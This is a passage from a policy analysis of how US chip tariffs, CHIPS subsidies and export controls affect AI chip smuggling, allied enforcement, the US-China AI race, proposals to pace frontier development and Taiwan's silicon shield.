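A provider can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several linked data centers, because the rule counts them together. The rule also applies if an owner starts renting to Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Data centers that were already over the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. But the requirement depends on what the supplier knows, so a customer that hides its Chinese ownership may still get access.

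The same rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a risk that buyers would pass the chips on. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) loosened some controls by letting the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there obtain advanced chips without a license. This followed a 2025 agreement in which the UAE also promised to invest in American data centers.

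Nobody has published a reliable count of smuggled chips. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), thinks the most important task of the hearings was to find out how many chips had reached China, and Huang didn't give a number.

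Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that obtained billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Its suppliers needed no license because it was Singaporean on paper. McGuire thinks NVIDIA's compliance failed badly, whether or not it knew where the chips were going. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) denies having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and argues that no company can stop smuggling alone. Making the chips in Phoenix wouldn't have resolved the uncertainty about the buyer and what happened after the sale.

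### What a subsidized company may build in China

The guardrails in the CHIPS Act are the clearest link between onshoring and export controls. A company that accepts an award promises not to make a "material expansion" of its chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. Under the Commerce Department's 2023 definition, a company may not add clean rooms or other space that increases an advanced-chip plant's capacity by more than 5%. The limit for existing mature-chip plants is 10%, and a company may build a new one only if at least 85% of its output goes into products used in the country where it is built.

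If a company breaks this promise, the department can demand the whole award back. The same penalty applies to joint research or technology licensing with certain Chinese and other foreign entities on technology that raises national security concerns. A company must also repay the full investment tax credit if it materially expands advanced chipmaking in China within ten years of putting the American plant into service.

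The $20 billion fab from the earlier example received a $2 billion grant and a $7 billion credit. Its owner would therefore risk $9 billion by expanding in China, and would do so only if the expansion were worth more than that. The risk stays at $9 billion throughout the ten years and then disappears.

No company had publicly lost an award under the guardrails by July 2026. Companies may be complying, but this is weak evidence that the guardrails work, because chipmakers also need American licenses to equip advanced plants in China and couldn't have expanded much there even without the guardrails.

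The guardrails matter most if a president relaxes the controls. An agency can change its licensing policy in a day, as the Commerce Department did for the H200 in January 2026, but a company that took CHIPS money would still have to repay it if it expanded in a country of concern. Intel's 2025 deal with the government kept these limits.

The guardrails restrict where chipmakers build and with whom they share technology. They do nothing about smuggling, because they don't cover who buys the chips and don't bind NVIDIA, which has no factory grant. They may also help Chinese chipmakers by keeping foreign rivals out, as Miao's simulation of SMIC suggested.

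The government could attach similar conditions to a tariff offset by giving duty-free quotas only to companies that stay out of advanced chipmaking in China. It could cancel a quota without having to recover money already spent. The published terms of the Taiwan deal include no such restriction on chipmaking in China. Losing a quota would also no longer be a penalty if the United States ended the tariff, while a CHIPS recipient's debt wouldn't depend on trade policy.

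### The 25% duty on chips for China

The duty on the H200 works differently, because the government collects money on a sale it used to forbid. Until January 2026, officials reviewed license applications to sell the chip to China with a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

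Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and officials still presume denial of applications to ship it directly from there to China. NVIDIA therefore has to bring the chips into the United States, where it owes the 25% duty and an American laboratory tests a sample from each batch before the chips leave again. Importers can often get a duty refunded when they re-export goods, but White & Case notes that the proclamation doesn't allow refunds for these chips.

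The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for license applications. The chips are routed through the United States so that the government can charge an import duty, which is formally neither, though in this case it has much the same effect as a tax on sales to China.

The licensing rule sets several other conditions:

- NVIDIA's total H200 shipments to China may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
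- The exports may not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely.

The licensing rule covers some chips slower than the H200 that the duty doesn't, such as NVIDIA's H100, whose memory is too slow for the tariff's bands. If NVIDIA got a license to send H100s to China, it would owe no duty on them.

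Onshoring would remove the duty. If NVIDIA had the H200 made and packaged in the United States, the chips could go to China without being imported. The license conditions would still apply, but the government would lose the 25% duty, so officials who wanted the revenue would have a reason to prefer that chips for China come from Taiwan.

### Does the revenue weaken the controls?

The duty has probably raised little money. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, or a million in total. But most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, and Beijing also restricted imports because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology.

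NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products in the quarter that ended on October 25 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If customs officials valued the chips at the full sale price, the duty came to about $600 million. AsiaOne also cites a report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. At $30,000 each, those would be worth $18 billion, so NVIDIA can't have counted most of them in that quarter's sales.

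Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the arrangement angered people who wanted to keep computing power from Chinese AI companies. One worry is that a government that earns money from each sale will be slower to refuse the next one. Huang defended selling to China, arguing that American companies shouldn't concede such a large market.

The money is unlikely to have swayed many officials, because $600 million a quarter is a tiny part of the federal budget. A more serious objection is that the duty doesn't make the sale any safer, because a chip has the same computing power after the importer pays the tax. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the new policy reduced the performance gap between restricted and permitted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.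 A 25% duty compensates for very little of this change.

It is hard to test whether the revenue affected later decisions. The same administration tightened the rules on remote access in November, which is some evidence that the revenue did not weaken enforcement, but NVIDIA was already giving up its H200 sales, so there was little revenue left to protect. President Trump also announced the permission and the fee together, so it is unclear whether he would have allowed the sales without the fee.

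The detour through the United States helps enforcement somewhat, because it gives officials a customs record and a test report for chips that would otherwise go straight from Taiwan. But these benefits come from the licensing rule, and the government could have required the same detour without charging a duty. Meanwhile, Congress is trying to limit the president's discretion. McGuire expects it to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year. The act would write the restrictions on selling NVIDIA's faster Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months.

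### Tariff threats and allied governments

The United States can't enforce controls on chipmaking machines well without the Netherlands and Japan, where ASML, Tokyo Electron and Nikon are based. Both governments restricted exports of advanced machines in 2023 after talks with the Biden administration, which hadn't threatened them with chip tariffs. Washington could still pressure them by claiming authority over foreign machines that contain American technology.

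There is some evidence that tariff pressure has helped the enforcement of export controls since 2025. In June 2025, during tariff talks with Washington, Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of companies that need a permit to buy sensitive goods. In August, the European Union promised in a joint trade statement to work toward security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to countries of concern. But Taiwan has its own reasons to keep advanced technology from China, and the EU's promise is vague and doesn't bind the Dutch government, which decides on ASML's export licenses.

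There is also evidence that tariffs can harm enforcement, though it comes from general tariffs, not chip tariffs. In September 2025, Washington extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. China responded with much stricter export controls on rare earths, which it was already using as leverage in the tariff dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) then suspended the new US rule for one year as part of a truce that November.

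The Netherlands had meanwhile taken control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen that the American rule would have covered. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, and European carmakers ran short of parts. The Dutch government had its own concerns about how Nexperia was run, so it wasn't simply acting for the United States. Still, an ally that faces retaliation for a measure like this and then sees the United States trade away a related rule has less reason to act first next time.

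South Korea and Japan provide less evidence. Both negotiated lower general tariffs in 2025 by promising large investments in the United States, and those deals were mostly about money. Stricter controls are particularly difficult for Seoul because they directly hurt its two biggest chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, which own large memory plants in China. The US Trade Representative's newly proposed duties on Korean goods add to the pressure but include no reward for closer cooperation on controls.

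Subsidies and tariffs also affect the toolmakers differently. Washington wants ASML to give up sales in China, and an American subsidy for new fabs creates customers whose orders could replace some of those sales. A tariff on chipmaking machines would make ASML's machines more expensive for its American customers while Washington was asking it to stop selling to Chinese ones.

Congress doesn't seem satisfied with the results of diplomacy. The MATCH Act, which McGuire also expects to pass by the end of the year, would ban exports to China of all ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the most advanced lithography tools that China can still buy. If the Dutch government objects, the United States may be able to enforce the ban through its control over American parts and technology, but getting Dutch inspectors to help would be harder.

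### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei

The strongest argument for American fabs as an enforcement tool is that TSMC in Taiwan made a large number of chips that ended up with Huawei. Since 2020, American rules have barred foundries from using American technology to make chips for Huawei without a license. In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found silicon that TSMC had made.

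TSMC reported the matter to the American authorities and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching design. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. In 2025, the think tank CSIS reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these pieces of silicon and that Huawei had them all. Each of Huawei's later Ascend 910C processors uses two, so the supply could be enough for about a million.

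An American fab would probably have accepted the order too. TSMC would have asked the customer the same questions in Phoenix as in Taiwan and received the same answers. A shipment from Phoenix to China needs an export filing, but the exporter decides how to classify the goods. Customs officers who opened a box of wafers couldn't tell AI processors from other advanced chips by sight.

The size of the order might have been a better clue. If each wafer yielded 50 working pieces, 2 million pieces would take 40,000 wafers, or two months of output at the capacity TSMC planned in 2020 for its Phoenix fab. An auditor who saw a little-known designer buying that much advanced capacity would have had good reason to ask what it was for. American officials could have done such an audit more easily in Arizona, but they would still have had to look for such orders, and they could have asked TSMC for the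 same figures from Taiwan.

Since January 2025, the rules have required foundries to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. They can do so if, for example, the designer is on an approved list or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion. The requirement applies to foundries in Taiwan, South Korea and Arizona, and it directly addresses the weakness in the Huawei case.

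McGuire thinks the government didn't fully enforce this rule at first, and a House member called on it to do so, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for foundries and packaging companies to clear chips from unapproved designers. Whether a foundry would stop an order like Sophgo's depends on whether it follows these rules, not on whether it is in Taiwan or Arizona.

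American fabs would give the government more power to punish a foundry, because more of the foundry's property would be within reach of American courts. Reuters reported in 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more over the Huawei chips. But the government would also have more to lose from a fight with TSMC, because it has presented the company's Phoenix fabs as one of its main achievements.

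Onshoring could take the first sale of a chip outside the controls. McGuire points out that current rules don't prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States, so a chip that went from an American fab to such a buyer wouldn't need an export license until it left the country. Congress could fix this by basing the license requirement on the buyer's ownership as well as the destination, as the rules already do abroad.

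### Solidigm's New York plants

Onshoring and export controls can also compete for the same company's money. Solidigm, an SK Hynix subsidiary, makes flash memory, which stores data in phones, computers and data centers. It dropped its $45 billion plan for Marcy, New York, on December 4, 2026, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). Its investment there could eventually have reached $100 billion.

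SK Hynix had wanted to expand its factory in Dalian, China, and use the income to help pay for the New York plants. It needed American licenses to send more chipmaking machines to Dalian, and Solidigm made the New York project conditional on getting them. The licenses still hadn't come when Solidigm withdrew.

In August 2025, the Commerce Department ended the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American machines into their Chinese plants. It intended to license what they needed to keep the plants running, but not to expand or upgrade them, so SK Hynix was asking for an exception for its Dalian expansion. SK Hynix also has a CHIPS award for its Indiana packaging plant. If the expansion had needed new clean rooms, it might have broken the CHIPS guardrails and put that award at risk even with an export license.

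The licensing delay put the project's federal tax credit at greater risk as the year went on. Anthony Picente, the county executive, mentioned both the missing licenses and the expiring credit, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). A 35% credit would have been worth $15.75 billion if the whole $45 billion had qualified, but construction had to begin by December 31. Licenses granted in January would have come too late for the credit unless Congress extended it.

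One of Reuters' sources also blamed the delay on a slowdown in the flash memory market. Prices fell across all product lines in November, and the research firm TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. Solidigm might have delayed the plants even with the licenses.

A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to clear a path for the investment. But the administration passed up $45 billion of investment and kept its stated policy on Chinese plants, which is better evidence of its will to enforce the controls than anything in the H200 case. The weakness was that it gave no clear answer. If officials had refused the licenses early in 2026, Solidigm would have had months to look for other financing before the credit expired.

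The direct stakes for AI safety were small. The New York plants would have made flash memory, so they wouldn't have added to the supply of the processors or high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. The Dalian expansion wouldn't have given China AI processors, though it would have put more American machines and trained workers there. The same conflict would matter much more with a company that made high-bandwidth memory in both countries.

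Export controls take away Chinese income that a company might use to build in the United States. A subsidy can replace that income, and an early grant or government loan would do this better than the tax credit, which comes later. A tariff threat makes it more expensive not to build but supplies no cash. Lee quotes an industry official who thinks Washington's two goals, more factories at home and fewer advanced chips in China, will squeeze South Korean chipmakers.

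The government could also have approved the licenses in exchange for the plants. That would have cost taxpayers less than a larger subsidy, but it would have meant allowing extra capacity in China to get American factories. Samsung, which makes flash memory in the Chinese city of Xi'an and is under the same pressure to build in the United States, would have had a strong reason to ask for the same terms.

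## Effects on the AI race between countries and companies

Washington uses export controls to keep Chinese AI developers behind American ones. A bigger American lead makes AI safer only if the leading companies use it to be more careful, and the best-known model of an AI race gives a reason they might.

### Why a lead can make the leader careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

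A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on what the paper calls enmity. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win only by going below 0.2. Its AI would then work less than 20% of the time, so winning is worth less than 0.2 to the follower. Losing is worth 0.2, because the leader's AI works 40% of the time and the follower values that success at half. The follower therefore gains nothing by cutting safety to win. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3 and would prefer that to losing.

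The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Leader's advantage | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 40% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five.

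Knowledge of capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. In the same example, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50% if neither team knows its own or the other's capabilities. This is a problem for compute oversight, because reports that show rivals how close they are could lead them to take more risks. But *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which publishing capabilities reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

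The model has one race and one winner, while real developers release one system after another and can't measure their lead precisely. There is some evidence that people behave as the model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' choices were affected by the size of the risk, but also by their opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind. This is weak evidence about companies because the participants were playing a game.

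The closest rivals of each leading American lab are other American labs, so even a large American lead over China doesn't let any of them slow down without risking being overtaken. A policy that gives all American labs more chips widens the country's lead over China without giving any single lab a lead over the others.

### The price and number of AI chips

A subsidy speeds up AI only if it increases the total number of AI chips. If TSMC builds a fab in Arizona instead of Taiwan, the supply stays about the same. But an additional fab making 20,000 wafers a month, with a tenth of them for AI, could add about 52,000 AI processors a month. The largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The fab could make that many processors every four months.

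If construction began now, a subsidized fab couldn't affect the speed of AI before about 2029. A tariff can raise the cost of data centers as soon as it takes effect, and The Next Web points out that companies are building them now.

The tariff in force has almost none of this effect, because nearly all AI processors enter the country duty-free. CCIA estimates that a broader 25% tariff covering data centers would raise the cost of building one by 15.6%. It now estimates that such a tariff would put $900 billion of the investment planned for 2027 to 2031 at risk, and warns that it would leave American technology companies at a disadvantage to China.

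The effect on the speed of AI progress would probably be small. A developer would get about 13.5% less computing power for the same budget. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between labs from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and a lab has to quadruple its research computing power to double its pace.

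Gan doesn't model tariffs, but the paper's formula also works for a cut in computing power. If labs spend the same share of their computing power on research, a 13.5% cut adds 0.8 months, or about 25 days, to the 18 months. If the tariff reduced computing power by a fifth, it would add 1.3 months.

The American lead over China would shrink slightly. Pilz and colleagues attribute about 75% of the performance in their dataset of AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China, a ratio of five to one. If the United States had 13.5% less computing power, the ratio would fall to 4.3 to one. These figures are rough because the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers and ends in early 2025.

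The number of AI chips in the world would fall even less. During a shortage, TSMC can sell every processor it makes, and buyers outside the United States would take many of the chips that American companies gave up. Export controls keep most of them from China, so the main winners would be data centers in places like Europe and the Gulf. Some of these would belong to American companies that had moved projects abroad.

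### Whether expensive chips make developers safer

Jensen and colleagues model how the price of computing power affects how much care developers take. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster.

Suppose chips become so cheap that a developer uses four times as much computing power for both safety and performance, and that this doubles the results of each. If better systems are no harder to keep safe, the odds of avoiding a disaster double, so cheap chips make the race safer. If a system that performs twice as well is four times as hard to keep safe, the odds halve, so cheap chips make the race more dangerous. A tariff on AI chips has the opposite effect in each case.

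Nobody has measured which case applies to frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues think performance and safety probably conflict substantially, which would favor higher chip prices. They derive their result for identical competitors who all pay the same price, which roughly describes the big American labs.

The result is different when only one competitor gets cheaper chips. A very large subsidy for one developer makes a disaster unlikely, because its rivals can't keep up and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can make one more likely by leading both sides to race harder. When safety and performance conflict, Jensen and colleagues prefer helping the more productive competitor, because bringing rivals closer together encourages them to cut corners on safety.

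An American tariff narrows the gap between the United States and China because Chinese developers don't pay it. It could therefore make the race among American labs a little safer and the race with China a little more dangerous. A fab subsidy lowers costs for everyone who can buy the chips, including companies in allied countries, and export controls keep most of that benefit from China.

Chip prices can also change the number of competitors. If a tariff hit borrowers such as CoreWeave hardest, as CCIA expects, it could leave more of the computing power with a few rich companies. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, fewer competitors usually means less danger. But a cloud company losing business wouldn't necessarily take an AI lab out of the race, because the lab might rent from someone else.

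### Slowing the frontier on purpose

Some people in the industry want AI to advance more slowly. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require outside testing, let the government block risky training and make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

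The argument for going slower is that safety research takes time. In Gan's model, knowledge about safety builds up month by month, so each month of delay leaves a lab better prepared when it reaches dangerous capabilities. Three labs in the model that race to the end in 18 months have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A shared limit on the computing power each lab spends on research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%.

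These figures aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario in which AI progresses very quickly, and Gan also reports results for a 25% risk. The model assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses human scientists, and it includes no foreign lab that ignores the common rule.

Even so, the model is useful for comparing a tariff with a pacing rule. One extra month at full speed reduces the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, so a tariff's 25-day delay would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. The shortest wait in Amodei's proposal is more than twice as long, and a lab would have to wait again for each much stronger model.

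A tariff also leaves the reasons to race in place, since each lab still wants to arrive first and bears only part of the danger it adds. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster. In the model, one lab's restraint achieves little because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

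The usual objection to slowing AI development is that others won't slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on human-level AI in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It warns that developers willing to ignore safety may be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. But the paper criticizes racing, and argues that it encourages secrecy and makes public debate harder.

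Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the danger of losing is exaggerated. It describes China as very far behind in chip production and following a "fast follow" strategy, in which it catches up with American chips and focuses on applying AI. If Chinese developers mostly follow, slower American progress at the frontier gives them less to copy but also time to catch up, so this argument supports a short delay better than a long one.

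Tariffs are a poor way to gain that time. They reduce the American lead without requiring anyone to spend the extra days on safety, and they also make computing power more expensive for safety researchers. A government that wants to slow frontier AI development can limit it directly, while one that wants to stay ahead of China has good reason to keep AI chips exempt from tariffs.

### When other governments respond

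Chip policy can also add to a race by provoking other governments. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes how this could happen. When a government finds that a shortage of AI chips, electricity or water is limiting its country's AI, it invests in increasing the supply. If it also starts to compare its AI power with a rival's, each investment by the rival gives it a reason to invest again. The rivals may then try to damage each other's supplies, and the paper mentions Iran's drone attacks on data centers. The paper's model is a diagram of assumed causes that hasn't yet been turned into a simulation, so readers can't tell from it how strong any of these reactions is.

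It is hard to blame the CHIPS Act for starting a subsidy race, because other governments moved first. China set up its Big Fund in 2014, Japan began its current program in 2021, and the European Commission proposed its own chips act six months before Congress passed the American one. The CHIPS Act's $39 billion may still have led other governments to spend more.

The effect of subsidies on AI safety depends on whether governments are bidding for the same fab or paying for additional ones. Suppose the United States and Japan both want the same TSMC fab. The United States offers $9 billion, Japan offers $10 billion, and the United States raises its offer to $11 billion. TSMC still builds only one fab, so the bidding costs American taxpayers an extra $2 billion without adding to the world's supply of AI chips. If each government pays for a fab that nobody would otherwise have built, the supply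 of chips grows and AI development may speed up everywhere. Many of the subsidized fabs make chips for cars or industrial equipment, which have little effect on the race.

Governments have mostly responded to the chip tariff with investment promises, and no major chip-producing economy has retaliated with its own chip tariff. That may be because the tariff is narrow and these economies depend on American customers and security guarantees. A second phase that taxed laptops and servers would affect many more exporters.

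China is the country most likely to retaliate, as it did in 2025 with stricter controls on rare earths. Chipmaking machines contain rare earths, so similar controls in response to a chip tariff could slow construction of the American fabs the tariff was meant to encourage. A shortage like that would also slow AI, but it would make cooperation harder. Gan's common rule works only if every lab follows it, and including Chinese labs would require an agreement between the American and Chinese governments.

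One advantage of tariffs is that a government can trade them away. Washington could offer to lift a tariff as part of an AI agreement, while a subsidized fab will stay where it is. But such bargains can also weaken export controls. In the 2025 truce with China, Washington's concessions included suspending an export control rule.

### China's own chips

China has its own plan to reduce its dependence on foreign chips. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that the government was drafting a five-year plan for a national network of AI data centers. About 80% of the technology would be Chinese, which would squeeze out NVIDIA and AMD. James (2026) doubts in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that Chinese factories can make enough chips to meet the projected 2028 timeline.

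Spread evenly over five years, the plan would cost $59 billion a year. CCIA's June estimate implies that companies planned to spend about $450 billion a year on American AI data centers, more than seven times as much. The actual gap between Chinese and American spending is smaller, because Chinese companies also build data centers outside the state plan.

China's drive to make its own chips began years before the CHIPS Act, and export controls have strengthened it much more than American onshoring has. An American fab takes no chips away from Chinese buyers, so onshoring itself has little effect on how many chips China needs to make at home.

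*US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Xiang Ligang, the head of a technology industry alliance in Beijing. Xiang expects broader American chip tariffs to have little direct effect on China's chipmakers, because American pressure on the advanced part of the industry comes mainly from export controls. Tariffs on laptops and servers could hurt Chinese electronics exporters, but Xiang thinks they could adjust. A state newspaper has reason to play down the damage, but the claim about chipmakers is probably right because China exports so few advanced processors.

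Tariffs and subsidies do differ in one way. The guardrails attached to American subsidies may speed up China's chipmaking by leaving more of its market to SMIC, as Miao's simulation suggested. A tariff without such guardrails has no similar effect.

Tariffs and subsidies affect the AI race much less than Washington's decision about which American chips China may buy. Allowing H200 sales to China gives Chinese AI labs more computing power now but leaves Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers, and blocking the sales does the reverse. Beijing has itself restricted H200 imports, which suggests that it will accept slower AI progress for a while to develop its chip industry over the long term.

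### The security case for American fabs

Bringing chip factories home, whether through tariffs or subsidies, affects the AI race most clearly by reducing dependence on Taiwan. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that losing Taiwan would hurt the West more than China. It recommends subsidies for domestic AI chip factories on security grounds.

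Suppose, using invented numbers, that American developers add 100 units of computing power a year, 90 of which depend on chips from Taiwan. Chinese developers add 20 units, all with Chinese chips. If a war or blockade stops Taiwan's exports, the Americans add only 10 units and the Chinese still add 20. If American fabs had made the chips for 40 of those 90 units, the Americans would add 50 and keep their lead.

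The loss would matter quickly because AI computing power grows so fast. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. If that growth continued elsewhere, a developer that stopped receiving new chips would have about half the computing power it had expected within nine months. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers cut back on safety as the race becomes closer, so a sudden loss of the American lead would be dangerous even without fighting between the two countries.

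American dependence on Taiwanese chips may also tempt China to stop Taiwan's exports if Beijing thinks it is losing the AI race, since this would hold back the United States while doing less harm to Chinese AI. Building fabs in the United States reduces that temptation.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is better known for its theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. According to Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the theory is that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, so they will prevent it with cyberattacks on the rival's data centers or even physical strikes. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney restates the argument as three claims that lead to two conclusions and examines how well founded they are.

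The argument has several weak points. A government might not notice how close its rival is, especially if the rival splits its training across many sites. An attack might cause only a short delay, and the country under attack might strike back instead of stopping.

Domestic fabs fit awkwardly with this theory, because Hendrycks and his co-authors want each side's AI projects to stay vulnerable but want America's chip supply to become less so. The conflict is limited because the theory concerns data centers. A superintelligence project would run on chips that a lab already has, and destroying a fab only stops the production of future ones. But if China believed it could no longer slow the United States by cutting off chips, attacking American data centers would become one of its few remaining options.

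### Taiwan's silicon shield

The main argument against moving chip production out of Taiwan is that its factories help prevent a war, an idea known as the silicon shield. The United States has a strong reason to defend an island that makes most of its advanced chips, and China has a reason not to attack one of its own suppliers. If the United States no longer needed Taiwan's chips, it might be less willing to fight for the island.

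Moving chip production to the United States weakens America's reason to defend Taiwan, but it doesn't change China's reason to avoid attacking. That reason depends on what Taiwan sells to Chinese buyers. Export controls have already cut off most of the advanced AI chips, though Chinese companies still buy many other chips from Taiwan.

American dependence on Taiwan's chips may matter less to deterrence than people assume. The Taiwan Relations Act, under which the United States sells weapons to Taiwan, dates from 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded. American leaders also care about Taiwan's democracy, its position in the western Pacific and the confidence of allies such as Japan. If these reasons would be enough for the United States to defend Taiwan, onshoring would insure it against losing Taiwan's chips without weakening deterrence much. Nobody can test this, since it depends on what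 a president would do in a crisis.

Beijing has used the argument too. Ma quotes a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, who described the January 2026 trade talks as an American attempt to hollow out Taiwan's industries with tariffs. Beijing wants the Taiwanese to distrust the United States, so its statement is weak evidence about whether the shield works. But it shows that the choice between tariffs and subsidies matters, because a tariff threat forces Taiwan's government to defend a deal made under pressure, while a subsidy lets TSMC decide for itself and gives Beijing less to criticize.

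Taiwan's "silicon shield" won't disappear soon. TSMC still plans to build most of its new plants in Taiwan and to start its newest processes there. Lutnick said on December 6 that American-made chips would eventually meet half of U.S. demand, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand*. Even then, the country would have to import the other half.

A slow shift of chipmaking to the United States is also dangerous. If Chinese leaders wanted to use Taiwan's chips against the United States, each fab that opened in Arizona would weaken that option, so they might decide to act early. The risk would be greatest in the years when American fabs are on the way but can't yet replace Taiwan's. Closer ties with Taiwan could reduce it. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) has chapters on insurance against dependence on foreign chip suppliers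 and on deeper chip cooperation with Taiwan, and a government can pursue both.

How well American fabs would protect the chip supply in a war also depends on the rest of the supply chain. A Phoenix fab that has to send its processors to Taiwan for packaging would be nearly useless for AI during a blockade. A tariff offset that rewards any American fab gives TSMC no particular reason to package chips in America. With a subsidy, the government can pay specifically for advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory, as it did with SK Hynix's plant in Indiana. Neither that plant nor TSMC's packaging plant in Arizona is open yet.
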